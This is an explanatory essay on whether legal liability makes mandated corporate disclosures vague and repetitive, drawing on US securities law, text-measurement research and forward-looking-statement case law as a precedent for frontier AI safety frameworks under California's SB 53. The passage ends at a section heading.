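# Boilerplate in Mandated Corporate Disclosures as a Precedent for Frontier AI Frameworks

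## Mandated disclosure, liability for its content, and the boilerplate question

A frontier AI framework describes how a large AI developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents. Publication was voluntary until the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, starting in January 2026. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about the framework. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have enacted broadly similar laws, which Bailey describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute.

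Developers still write these texts themselves, and a company that can be fined for what it writes has a reason to commit itself to little. Critics therefore fear that the frameworks will turn into boilerplate, wording so generic or widely copied that it reveals little about the particular company. Boilerplate drift is movement toward such wording over successive years or versions.

Investors, lawyers and regulators have long made the same complaint about listed companies' forecasts and risk warnings, privacy policies, and corporate statements on governance and climate. Those texts also carry some degree of content liability, meaning legal exposure for what a published text says rather than for the conduct it describes. They have existed long enough for researchers to count the words and compare versions, so they can help show whether content liability or something else makes a text worse.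 The AI laws are too new to provide that evidence.

Some of California's choices depend on the answer to the boilerplate question. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design decisions the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. In November 2026, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced a recommendation that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies.

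Companies and watchdogs have already disagreed over what a framework's wording requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group said the framework required special safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI wrote loosely on purpose, but the unclear wording gave it a defense that clearer wording would have ruled out.

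### Falsehoods, half-truths and silence

Mandated disclosure laws require a company to publish information that it might prefer to keep private, and they depend on outsiders to act on it, such as investors who sell, customers who leave and journalists who ask questions. US securities law is the most developed example. Companies with publicly traded shares file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules set content requirements for the report, meaning that they list the matters it must cover. SB 53 also has a content requirement. It lists ten topics on which a developer must describe its approach, but mostly leaves the approach to the developer.

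Separate rules require the published text to be true. They usually apply only to material statements. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a wrong sales figure in an annual report can lead to a lawsuit, while a wrong street address is harmless. SB 53 uses "materially" without defining it. The disclosures it requires are for the general public and the state, and a court will have to decide what a reasonable member of that audience would find important.

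A statement can mislead without containing anything false. The leading recent authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored, among other liquids, No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Item 303, an SEC content requirement, had obliged Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind, and that its silence therefore broke Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main rule against misleading investors.

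The Court unanimously rejected that argument. Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and also half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a fact needed to make them accurate. It does not cover pure omissions, where the company says nothing about a matter. If Macquarie had written that demand for its tanks rested on a healthy fuel-oil market and left out the sulfur cap, Moab could have argued that this was a half-truth. Silence can still expose a company to legal action under other rules. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files when it offers securities to the public, and the SEC can itself pursue a company that ignores Item 303.

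A content requirement combined with a rule against half-truths gives companies a reason to write generic sentences. Saying nothing breaks the content requirement, but adding detail gives opponents more statements to test and more places where a missing fact could mislead. A single general sentence on the required topic may satisfy the requirement and leave opponents little to challenge.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on an internet forum, objected that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. tlevin, who wrote the explainer, answered that companies cannot stay silent because the law also makes them publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter maintained that the incentive would remain in interviews and blog posts, where the law does not require any particular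 content. Even for the required documents, tlevin's answer depends on companies having to give sufficient detail, which tlevin thought SB 53 "probably" required. The answer is much weaker if a generic paragraph satisfies the law.

### Longer, vaguer, less informative

People who call a document boilerplate may mean that it is too long, is too vague or tells them nothing new. A text can have any one of these faults without the others.

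A manufacturer might write one year, "We expect the closure of our Ohio plant in June to cost $40 million," and the next year, "We may from time to time incur significant costs from changes to our operations." Both sentences have fourteen words, but the second has less specificity, the extent to which a text names particular people, places, amounts, dates or thresholds. If the manufacturer instead reprints the Ohio sentence after everyone has read it in the newspaper, specificity is unchanged, but informativeness, which is how much readers learn that they did not already know, falls to zero. A vaguer text can also be informative. If a company has promised a June closure in three successive filings and then deletes the month, an attentive investor learns that the date is in doubt.

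In real filings too, the length and repetitiveness of a disclosure don't reliably show whether it informs investors. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, summarizing their research in *The Ever-Expanding 10-K* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, report that the median annual report more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, from about 23,000 words to about 49,000. Three topics accounted for nearly all of the growth: fair-value accounting, internal financial controls and risk factors, the section listing what could make a company's securities risky. Text on all three was unusually complex and repetitive. Yet investors seem to have learned something from the risk factors, since trading and share prices moved with them, while the researchers found no such sign for the other two topics.

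How much vagueness matters depends on what the document is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) documents discretionary language and deferred commitments in the frameworks, and notes that such wording may suit a company still learning how to manage new risks. It is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to check conduct against the text. Numerical thresholds would be easier for outsiders to check than qualitative wording, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power.

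### A choice between two sentences

The argument that liability makes disclosures vague is basically arithmetic. Suppose an AI developer must describe how it tests new models. It can write "An outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days before release" or "We conduct appropriate testing before release". The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

Customers, investors and recruits trust the precise sentence more, so it is worth 5 to the company and the vague one 2. The precise sentence has a 10% chance of proving false, because a laboratory might drop out or a rival's launch might tempt the company to hurry. The vague sentence has a 1% chance, since almost any testing is "appropriate" to someone. If a sentence proves false the company pays a penalty P, which covers the fine, the lawyers and the bad press. The company compares:

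- precise sentence: 5 − 0.10 × P
- vague sentence: 2 − 0.01 × P

The vague sentence is the better choice when 0.09 × P exceeds 3, which means a penalty above about 33. In general, this threshold is the extra benefit of precision divided by the extra chance that the precise sentence proves false. The table shows the results on either side of the threshold and what can reverse them.

| Situation | Precise sentence | Vague sentence | Better choice |
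|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 3.0 | 1.8 | Precise |
| Penalty of 50 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Vague |
| Penalty of 50, plus an expected charge of 2.5 for vagueness | 0.0 | −1.0 | Precise |
| Penalty of 50, and readers value precision at 7 instead of 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Precise |
| Penalty of 50, and the company spends 1 to cut the 10% chance to 2% | 3.0 | 1.5 | Precise |

A regulator could penalize vagueness by, say, rejecting generic text in one case out of four, with a loss to the company of 10 each time. Readers can have the same effect without a regulator if they reward precision or treat a vague sentence as a sign that the company has something to hide.

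In the last row, the company leaves its wording unchanged but books the laboratory early and keeps a second one in reserve. If the penalty were below 12.5, these precautions would cost more than they saved, so the company would not take them. A high penalty can therefore lead a company either to write vaguely or to keep its promises, depending on how much keeping them costs. In this example, the vague sentence is better only if reliability costs more than 2.5.

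This gives a reason to expect different results for different kinds of text. A company can't make next year's oil price match its forecast, however much it spends, but a developer has a good deal of control over whether it runs its own tests. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments about a fast-changing field can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and that staff then follow the letter of a rule they think unreasonable. He also thinks policies that look frustratingly vague can have a large effect in the right setting. If he is right, a company that makes a precise promise may give up better things it could have done instead.

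The example also shows why the size of the actual penalty matters. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Both changes lower the fines a developer can expect for writing precisely. A single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that must publish a framework, so if liability does push developers toward vague wording, fear of publicity or of several violations at once may matter more than the fine.

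### The argument that liability improves a text

Without a penalty for false statements, a careless developer can publish the same precise sentence about the outside laboratory as a careful one. Readers cannot tell the two developers apart, so they discount what both say. Now suppose the penalty is 50 again, and the sentence has a 2% chance of proving false at the careful developer and a 30% chance at the careless one. The careful developer still gains 4 by publishing it, but the careless developer would lose 10, so it publishes the vague sentence instead. Readers can then believe the precise sentence, because a careless developer would lose by publishing it. On this view, some vague disclosures are a sign that liability is working.

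Liability can also push companies to warn more fully. Under a rule against half-truths, a company that has spoken about a subject protects itself by adding the awkward facts, and an investor who read a clear warning has trouble claiming to have been misled. But the same motive can produce many trivial warnings. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence report that some people blame bloated filings on corporate lawyers, who advise clients to disclose every related detail, material or not, as protection against lawsuits. They also point out that this advice may backfire, since the company can later be held to account for each sentence it adds. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether liability makes disclosures shorter or longer, or whether readers benefit from the change.

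### Other causes of boilerplate

If liability causes boilerplate, disclosures should change when courts or legislators change companies' legal exposure, and companies that face more lawsuits should write differently from those that face few. At least four other causes can also make documents look alike, so each of the older cases needs to be checked against them.

New disclosure rules are the best-documented alternative explanation, at least for the length of disclosures. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that disclosure on each of the three growing topics increased sharply in the years when the associated standard took effect. Requiring every company to answer the same question also encourages similar answers, whatever the penalty for a wrong one.

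Businesses have also become more complex. A company with subsidiaries in thirty countries and a derivatives portfolio has more to explain than a regional grocer. But complexity cannot fully explain the growth of annual reports, because every section grew substantially even after the researchers accounted for changes in the companies and the economy.

Reusing last year's text takes little effort, and text copied from a competitor has already been reviewed by that competitor's lawyers. By 2013 the median annual report repeated about 3,300 words verbatim from one section to another, which looks more like convenience than legal strategy. If convenience is the main cause of boilerplate, the same sentences should also appear in documents that nobody is likely to sue over.

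If nobody reads closely enough to notice precision, the precise sentence in the example is worth 2, the same as the vague one, and even a tiny penalty for precision makes the vague one the better choice. Readers' inattention can therefore explain vague text on its own, but it can also strengthen the effect of liability. When a study finds vaguer text after a new liability rule, both may be causes.

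AI developers also have reasons unrelated to liability for weakening their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and recast several other commitments as recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the old thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. However, Anthropic had by then also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, so comparing successive versions of its best-known policy could miss any effect the law had on the text that matters in court.

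## How researchers measure boilerplate, specificity and repetition

Nobody can read enough annual reports to judge whether a whole market's disclosures have become more generic. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), for example, analyzed 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies. Studies of that size rely on programs that count phrases, names, figures and repeated sentences. These counts are easy to produce and anyone can reproduce them, but they only roughly approximate what a careful reader would notice.

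### Phrases that many companies share

A widely used measure of boilerplate comes from Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, who studied English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies outside the United States. Their program lists the four-word sequences in all the reports from one country and records how many reports contain each. It flags every sentence with a sequence that appears in at least 60% of the reports. It then removes sentences with a sequence found in more than 80%, because the very commonest sequences are mostly harmless grammar ("as a result of") or language that regulators require. The score is:

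- boilerplate = words in the remaining flagged sentences ÷ all words in the report

The average report scored about 7%. Different authors rarely use the same four words in a row by chance, even when they write about the same subject.

The cutoffs are judgment calls, and they greatly affect the results. Dyer and colleagues count a four-word phrase if at least 75% of companies use it in a given year, with no upper limit. Under that rule, 29% of the words in the median US report are boilerplate. In the same collection of documents, a phrase found in 70% of them would count only under the earlier rule, while one found in 90% would count only under Dyer and colleagues' rule. The 7% and 29% figures are therefore not comparable. Scores are more useful for comparing companies or years under one fixed rule.

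A company's boilerplate score depends on what other companies write. If a company's lawyer writes an original sentence and most other companies copy it, the sentence becomes boilerplate in the first company's filing too, even though its wording has not changed.

### Names and figures

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measure specificity with a named-entity recognizer, software that finds names and figures in a text and sorts them into categories. They use seven categories: people, places, organizations, percentages, dollar amounts, times and dates.

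- specificity = number of named entities ÷ all words

Researchers often report the number of such entities per 1,000 words. The median report in Dyer and colleagues' sample has about 51.

To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate how specific 95 risk sections were. Across 94 responses, the correlation between the students' ratings and the program's scores was 0.51. That is respectable for such a crude count, but the count misses much of what people mean by "specific." A company can raise its score by mentioning that it was founded in Delaware in 1987, which has little to do with its risks, while "Our only supplier of lithium has stopped shipping" scores zero even though it describes a specific risk.

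### Repetition from year to year and within a report

For stickiness, the share of a text carried over from the previous version, Dyer and colleagues look for eight-word sequences that also appear in the company's report from the year before:

- stickiness = words in sentences with at least one such sequence ÷ all words

The median is 67%. Their measure of redundancy, or repetition within one report, is the share of words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same document. The median is 6%, which is certainly an underestimate because a repeated sentence isn't counted if even one word is changed.

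Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, take another approach to change over time. They study the MD&A, the section of an annual report in which managers discuss the company's results. Their starting point is that an MD&A may be uninformative if it barely changes after the company's economic situation has changed a lot. They turn each year's text into a list of word counts and compare the lists:

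- cosine similarity = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)
- change = 1 − cosine similarity

Here a and b are the number of times a given word appears in this year's text and last year's, and Σ sums over all words. The similarity is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Brown and Tucker also give less weight to words that are common across filings. They adjust for length because two long documents share more words by chance than two short ones.

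### Two warnings scored by hand

Suppose a manufacturer prints this generic warning two years running:

> Changes in economic conditions could adversely affect our business. There can be no assurance that our mitigation efforts will succeed.

A second manufacturer prints a more particular one:

> Our Dayton plant makes 60% of our brake valves. A strike there after March 31 could adversely affect our sales.

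Last year the second warning had "45%" instead of "60%" and "June 30" instead of "March 31". Both texts have 20 words. Suppose also that "could adversely affect our" and "there can be no" are the only phrases common enough to count as boilerplate.

| Measure | Generic warning | Particular warning |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | (9 + 11) ÷ 20 = 100% | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% |
| Specificity | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, or 150 per 1,000 words |
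| Stickiness | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 0 ÷ 20 = 0% |
| Change (unweighted) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 23 ÷ 26 = 0.12 |

The three entities are Dayton, 60% and March 31. For the last row, "our" appears three times in the particular warning and 17 other words appear once each, so the squared counts sum to 9 + 17 = 26 in both years. "Our" and 14 of the other words also appear in last year's text, so the numerator is 9 + 14 = 23.

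The particular warning scores better on every measure, but some of its scores are odd. A single stock phrase causes the whole sentence about the strike, including the date, to count as boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence worried about this problem and reran their analysis without counting sentences that contained informative numbers, and their conclusions did not change.

Stickiness is 0% even though 17 of the 20 words are unchanged from last year, because every eight-word sequence in either sentence includes a changed figure. The same edits are minor by the cosine measure. An investor would care most about the rise in the plant's share of production from 45% to 60%, but neither measure distinguishes that from an unimportant change.

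### Generic wording and standardized wording

People use "boilerplate" both for wording that names nothing in particular and for wording that everyone else uses. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, measure these two properties separately. They call a text non-specific if it has few named entities for its length, compared with the text from the company's most similar competitor. To measure standardization, they list three-word phrases that are common in the company's industry. A sentence is standardized if it contains at least ten of these phrases, or if they make up at least 10% of its three-word phrases. The text's standardization score is the share of its words that are in standardized sentences.

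The correlation between the two measures was only 22%, so how standardized a risk section is does little to predict how specific it is. "Our machines are temperamental and may let us down" is generic, but its wording is not standard. A sentence about a lease may follow a template that thousands of companies use and still give the address, rent and expiry date.

Standardized wording can also convey important news. A company that reports "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a "going concern" uses nearly the same words as every other company in that position, but shareholders still learn that it may not survive the coming year. The phrase is informative because companies generally use it only when it applies, whereas almost any company can include a warning about economic conditions in any year.

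Dyer and colleagues suggest that common wording may also help readers spot an unusual disclosure. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a study of documents from initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015, links greater use of boilerplate to some gains in efficiency.

Different measures can support opposite conclusions about whether a reform improved disclosure. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (Aikawa and Yoshida, 2026) followed 1,977 Japanese companies before and after a 2019 reform that asked for more specific risk descriptions. Risk sections became roughly 60% longer. Companies also reused less of the previous year's text, as average stickiness, which is based on character-by-character edits, fell from 0.957 to 0.922. But specificity also fell, from 0.055 to 0.049, and the share of formulaic sentences stayed at about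 33%.

### Readability indices

The Gunning Fog index is the most common measure of how hard a financial text is to read:

- Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The result is meant to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. The median US annual report scores about 21, which would imply that readers need a doctorate. The generic warning above averages ten words per sentence, and five of its 20 words (25%) are long, so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 25) = 14. The particular warning has one long word (5%), "adversely", so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6.

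If the Dayton plant made catalytic converters instead of brake valves, the sentence's Fog score would rise from 6 to 10, although an investor in car parts wouldn't need four more years of school to understand it. "Company" and "customer" also count as difficult words. Lang and Stice-Lawrence make the broader objection that Fog mixes the complexity of the business with the complexity of the writing. A bank that starts to explain its derivatives will probably score worse, even if it explains them well.

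*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) proposes defining a readable disclosure as one that effectively communicates information relevant to a company's value. The Fog index doesn't measure whether a disclosure contains such information or whether readers understood it. In *Textual Analysis in Finance*, Loughran and McDonald (2021) go further, arguing that it is unclear what readability measures capture and that researchers should measure complexity instead.

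### Language models as judges

A language model can both assess meaning and count phrases, so it might correctly classify the sentence about lithium as specific, but it is hard to show that its classifications are right.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed the best-known measure of this kind. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, to summarize MD&A sections and the calls in which managers discuss results with analysts. They then calculated how much shorter the summaries were:

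- bloat = (length of original − length of summary) ÷ length of original

"Bloated Disclosures: Can ChatGPT Help Investors Process Information?" measures bloat as the share of a text's length that a language model cuts when summarizing it, on the assumption that the model removes what is redundant or irrelevant. If the model cuts a 1,000-word section to 250 words, bloat is 0.75. Among the Disney calls in the sample, the one from November 2022 had the highest bloat, and much of it dealt with less relevant subjects such as the company's 100th anniversary. The paper reports that the tone of the summaries explained share-price reactions better than the tone of the originals, and that bloated disclosures were associated with less efficient prices.

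In a notice on the January 2024 draft, Kim and colleagues called those market findings preliminary and said they were reevaluating their data, methods and conclusions. The measure looked reliable in the narrower sense that the lengths hardly varied when they repeated the Disney summaries 50 times. But a model can consistently cut the wrong details. A summary might well drop the Dayton plant, and the measure would then count the most specific detail in the text as bloat.

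More recent work uses models to classify disclosures directly. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a model to label statements about AI in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Its example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". To count as substantive, a risk statement must describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

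Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that one person had labeled. They measured agreement as the number of labels the person and the model shared, divided by the number that either assigned. Agreement was 0.73 on the broad type of statement, such as whether it described a use of AI or a risk from it, but only 0.33 on which of ten kinds of risk it described. They also settled every disagreement by hand, and think that many of the model's extra labels were valid. Neither score tests the boilerplate rating, so their finding that 41.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, while only 4.3% did so substantively, rests on a rating with less support than the rest of the method.

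The choice of model also affects the result. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores different models gave the same company calls for subjects such as climate risk and political risk. The average dispersion between models was about 0.62 standard deviations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a project in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 MD&A sections using the same rubric, to measure how far companies tailor their text to algorithmic readers. Using two models exposes disagreements, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

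Researchers have built more specialized scores for vagueness in privacy policies and lack of detail in climate commitments. These scores also need to be checked against something other than the model or word list that produced them.

### Truth, conduct and motive

If the Dayton plant really makes 30% of the valves, the specific warning is false, but its specificity score is still 0.15. Hope and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning assumes companies can withhold details but cannot supply false ones. That assumption may be fair where lawsuits are common, but it is a poor one for a document that nobody checks.

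The scores also don't measure conduct. An AI developer that promises 30 days of outside testing gets the same score whether it runs the tests or cancels them. Someone would have to check the testing records to find out which it did.

A score also doesn't show why the wording changed. If the sentence about Dayton disappeared next year, specificity would fall by the same amount whether the company feared a lawsuit, had signed a new contract with the union or had hired a different lawyer. To isolate a cause, researchers need a comparison group. Lang and Stice-Lawrence used the mandatory adoption of international accounting standards, which was largely outside companies' control. They compared the change in adopters' reports with the change in other companies' reports over the same period, and found that boilerplate fell among adopters relative to the others. The same design could test a new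 liability rule if some similar companies were not subject to it.

### Testing whether readers learned anything

None of the text measures captures informativeness directly, so researchers usually test for it by looking at share prices around the filing date. They estimate what a share's return would have been given the rest of the market, then subtract this estimate from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If the estimate is a 1% fall over three days and the share falls 3%, its abnormal return is −2%.

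Hope and colleagues add up a company's abnormal returns from the day before its 10-K filing to the day after, then take the absolute value. A specific warning can lower the share price by revealing a danger or raise it by ruling out a worse one, and either movement suggests that investors learned something. More specific risk sections were associated with larger movements, after controlling for, among other things, the report's length, the specificity of the rest of the report and the reaction to the company's earnings announcement.

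Companies that write specific warnings might be ones whose share prices move more at filing time regardless of what they write. To check, researchers compared the specificity of risk sections filed in 2006 with market reactions to the same companies' filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required these sections in annual reports. The relationship between specificity and market reaction disappeared, which makes that explanation less likely.

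A weak market reaction is harder to interpret, because the filing may contain nothing new or investors may not have read it closely. Brown and Tucker found that prices moved more when the MD&A had changed more, but that this relationship had weakened over the preceding decade. They took this to mean that the MD&A had become less useful, though investors paying less attention could have produced the same pattern.

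Testing disclosures against later outcomes avoids some of this problem. Morgan Stanley analysts publish an optimistic, a pessimistic and a central valuation of each company they cover. If the three are $130, $80 and $100, the spread is (130 − 80) ÷ 100 = 0.5. If analysts understand a company's risks, the spread should be wider for companies whose shares later end up far from the central valuation. Hope and colleagues compared companies whose risk sections were in the top fifth for specificity with those in the bottom fifth, and found that the spread predicted the size of this gap over the next 12 months only for the top fifth. This is better evidence than a three-day price movement because the analysts' judgments were tested over a year, but companies that write specifically may also be easier to analyze for other reasons.

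Experiments can separate the effect of wording from everything else about a company. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more specific warnings made participants more willing to invest when the text concentrated on the causes of a risk, because the risk felt more knowable. This suggests that specific wording can reassure people as well as inform them, so a change in share price after a detailed filing may reflect both effects.

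## Forward-looking statements under the 1995 US safe harbor

Forecasts are a hard case for content liability because even an honest and careful one can turn out wrong. The SEC generally prohibited them in companies' filings until 1973. Horwich (2010) recounts in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that after the SEC relented, companies were sometimes sued when their published projections didn't come true.

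### Lawsuits over failed forecasts

By the early 1990s, technology companies, accountants and securities firms were complaining about "fraud by hindsight". They said that when a company's share price dropped sharply, lawyers would sue within hours or days, citing the drop as evidence that the company had deceived investors. They also said that discovery, in which the lawyers could demand internal documents and testimony, was so expensive that even innocent companies settled. The SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) describes this complaint and the opponents' reply that the evidence did not support it.

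A congressional report on the reform bill described a "muzzling effect" in which managers withheld forecasts for fear that a wrong one would bring a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a large group of investors). Some evidence supports this. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) cites research showing that US companies issued fewer forecasts, of both good and bad news, than companies in Canada, where lawsuits are less common.

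The SEC's 1979 rules protected forecasts that companies made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, a test much like the good-faith exemption in California's AI law. But a judge could not apply the test without looking into the facts, so companies still had to pay for discovery. The courts' own "bespeaks caution" doctrine worked better because it let a judge find that sufficient warnings had made a failed forecast immaterial. In 1993, for instance, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over projections in a prospectus for one of Donald Trump's casinos because the accompanying warnings had removed any misleading effect. According to Horwich, Congress drew on this doctrine in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which it passed over President Clinton's veto.

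### Three routes to protection

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a statement from liability if set conditions are met. The one in the 1995 Act covers forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections, plans for future operations and the assumptions behind them. An investor's lawsuit over such a statement fails if any one of these is true:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful cautionary language, meaning warnings that name important factors that could make the forecast wrong.
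- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

Actual knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, which appeals courts have accepted as enough in other Rule 10b-5 suits. Cautionary language can end a case sooner, however, because a judge can compare the forecast with the warnings and dismiss the suit before discovery. An executive on a conference call can rely on warnings in a written document by referring listeners to it. The safe harbor excludes some statements, including those made in initial public offerings and formal financial statements, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing its own cases.

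In the earlier example of a developer choosing between two sentences, a high penalty made the vague one safer. The safe harbor gives companies a reason to make their warnings specific, because specific warnings protect a company's forecast and generic ones may not.

### How courts read "meaningful"

The congressional report said that boilerplate warnings would not be enough, but the Act does not define "meaningful". The federal appeals courts had to define it, and their rulings bind only the lower courts in their own circuits.

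The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999) favored companies. Ivax, a drugmaker, had listed various risks but not the one that caused much of its loss, a writedown of goodwill. The court held that a company must warn of risks similar in significance to the one that makes its forecast wrong, so that investors know how dangerous the investment is, but need not name that particular risk.

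Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, was more demanding. Baxter, which makes medical products, had missed analysts' expectations, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. The Seventh Circuit objected that Baxter's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. The court allowed discovery because it could not tell from the documents alone whether Baxter had warned of what the company then considered its main risks. Some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting if good warnings no longer guaranteed an early dismissal. A January 2007 review by the law firm Paul Weiss found that this had not happened.

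In *Slayton v. American Express Company* (2010), the Second Circuit considered a quarterly report in which American Express had predicted lower losses on high-yield debt. The court held that a warning is not meaningful if it misleads readers about existing facts. American Express won anyway, because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew the prediction was false. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, still treated the case as a reminder to pay close attention to cautionary language.

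The D.C. Circuit drew on all three rulings in a case about Harman International, a maker of audio and navigation equipment. In April 2007 its chief executive, Sidney Harman, told analysts that the company planned to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices in the fiscal year ending in June. The company had sold only 300,000 in the first nine months, but he said the plan was "proceeding" and that inventory would fall from $75 million at the end of March to about $15 million by the end of June.

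A moderator had opened the call by saying that forward-looking statements were "subject to risks and uncertainties" and referred listeners to the company's SEC filings. The annual report warned that sales could suffer if the company failed to "develop, introduce and achieve market acceptance of new and enhanced products". According to the investors' complaint, a design change early that year had already made the older devices in the warehouse obsolete. By June the company had agreed to sell 100,000 of them for $240 each instead of the usual $350, and it missed its annual target by more than 200,000 units. In September the finance chief told analysts that the navigation business was still growing, and the company relied on essentially the same warnings as in April.

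Rogers (2015), in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation*, explained why these warnings failed. The moderator's remarks and much of the annual report could have applied to almost any company. The more specific statements misled investors because they disclosed that Harman held a lot of inventory but not that the inventory was obsolete, and presented as a possibility something that had already happened. Rogers quoted an earlier court's comparison with someone who warns a hiking companion that "there might be a ditch ahead" when the Grand Canyon is one foot away. The court also counted the unchanged wording in September against Harman. It was ruling only on whether the suit could proceed, so it assumed the investors' allegations were true.

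Under this reading, a company can reuse a warning while its circumstances stay the same. Reusing it after they change is a legal risk, because the old text becomes evidence that nobody tailored the warning to the forecast.

### Whether good warnings protect a lie

In Harris, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that when warnings are meaningful, the defendants' state of mind is "irrelevant". On that reading, the safe harbor could protect an executive who issues a forecast he knows is false, as long as meaningful warnings accompany it.

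Horwich defends this position. The Act joins its routes to protection with "or", so a company needs to satisfy only one. According to the congressional report, courts should examine only the warnings, not the speaker's state of mind. Congress also wanted judges to be able to dismiss weak suits early, which they could not do under the 1979 rules because good faith was a question of fact. Horwich concedes there may be policy reasons for a different safe harbor, but thinks this is the one Congress wrote.

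In *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, Brinker objects that this reading amounts to "if there is caution, there is never fraud". Brinker argues that if a company knows its forecast is false, that knowledge is itself an important factor for investors, and warnings that conceal it are not meaningful. Brinker adds that companies have less need of such broad protection because the Act separately requires investors to allege detailed facts about a defendant's state of mind before a suit can proceed. The SEC took a narrower position in *Harris*, arguing that warnings should not protect a company that knowingly left out a fact far more important than the risks it listed.

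In Harman, the D.C. Circuit did not have to settle the dispute, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in February 2016. But the decision makes the dispute less important in practice. A manager who knows that a forecast will fail usually knows it because of an existing fact, such as a warehouse full of obsolete devices, and a warning that treats that fact as only a possibility is inadequate regardless of what the manager was thinking. The two sides would still disagree about a manager who simply did not believe the sales target.

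The answer also affects how much companies gain from writing good warnings. Horwich's reading gives them the strongest incentive, since careful wording alone can end a lawsuit. Brinker's reading protects investors better against lies, but companies can be less sure that good warnings will end a lawsuit.

### Forecasts after the Act

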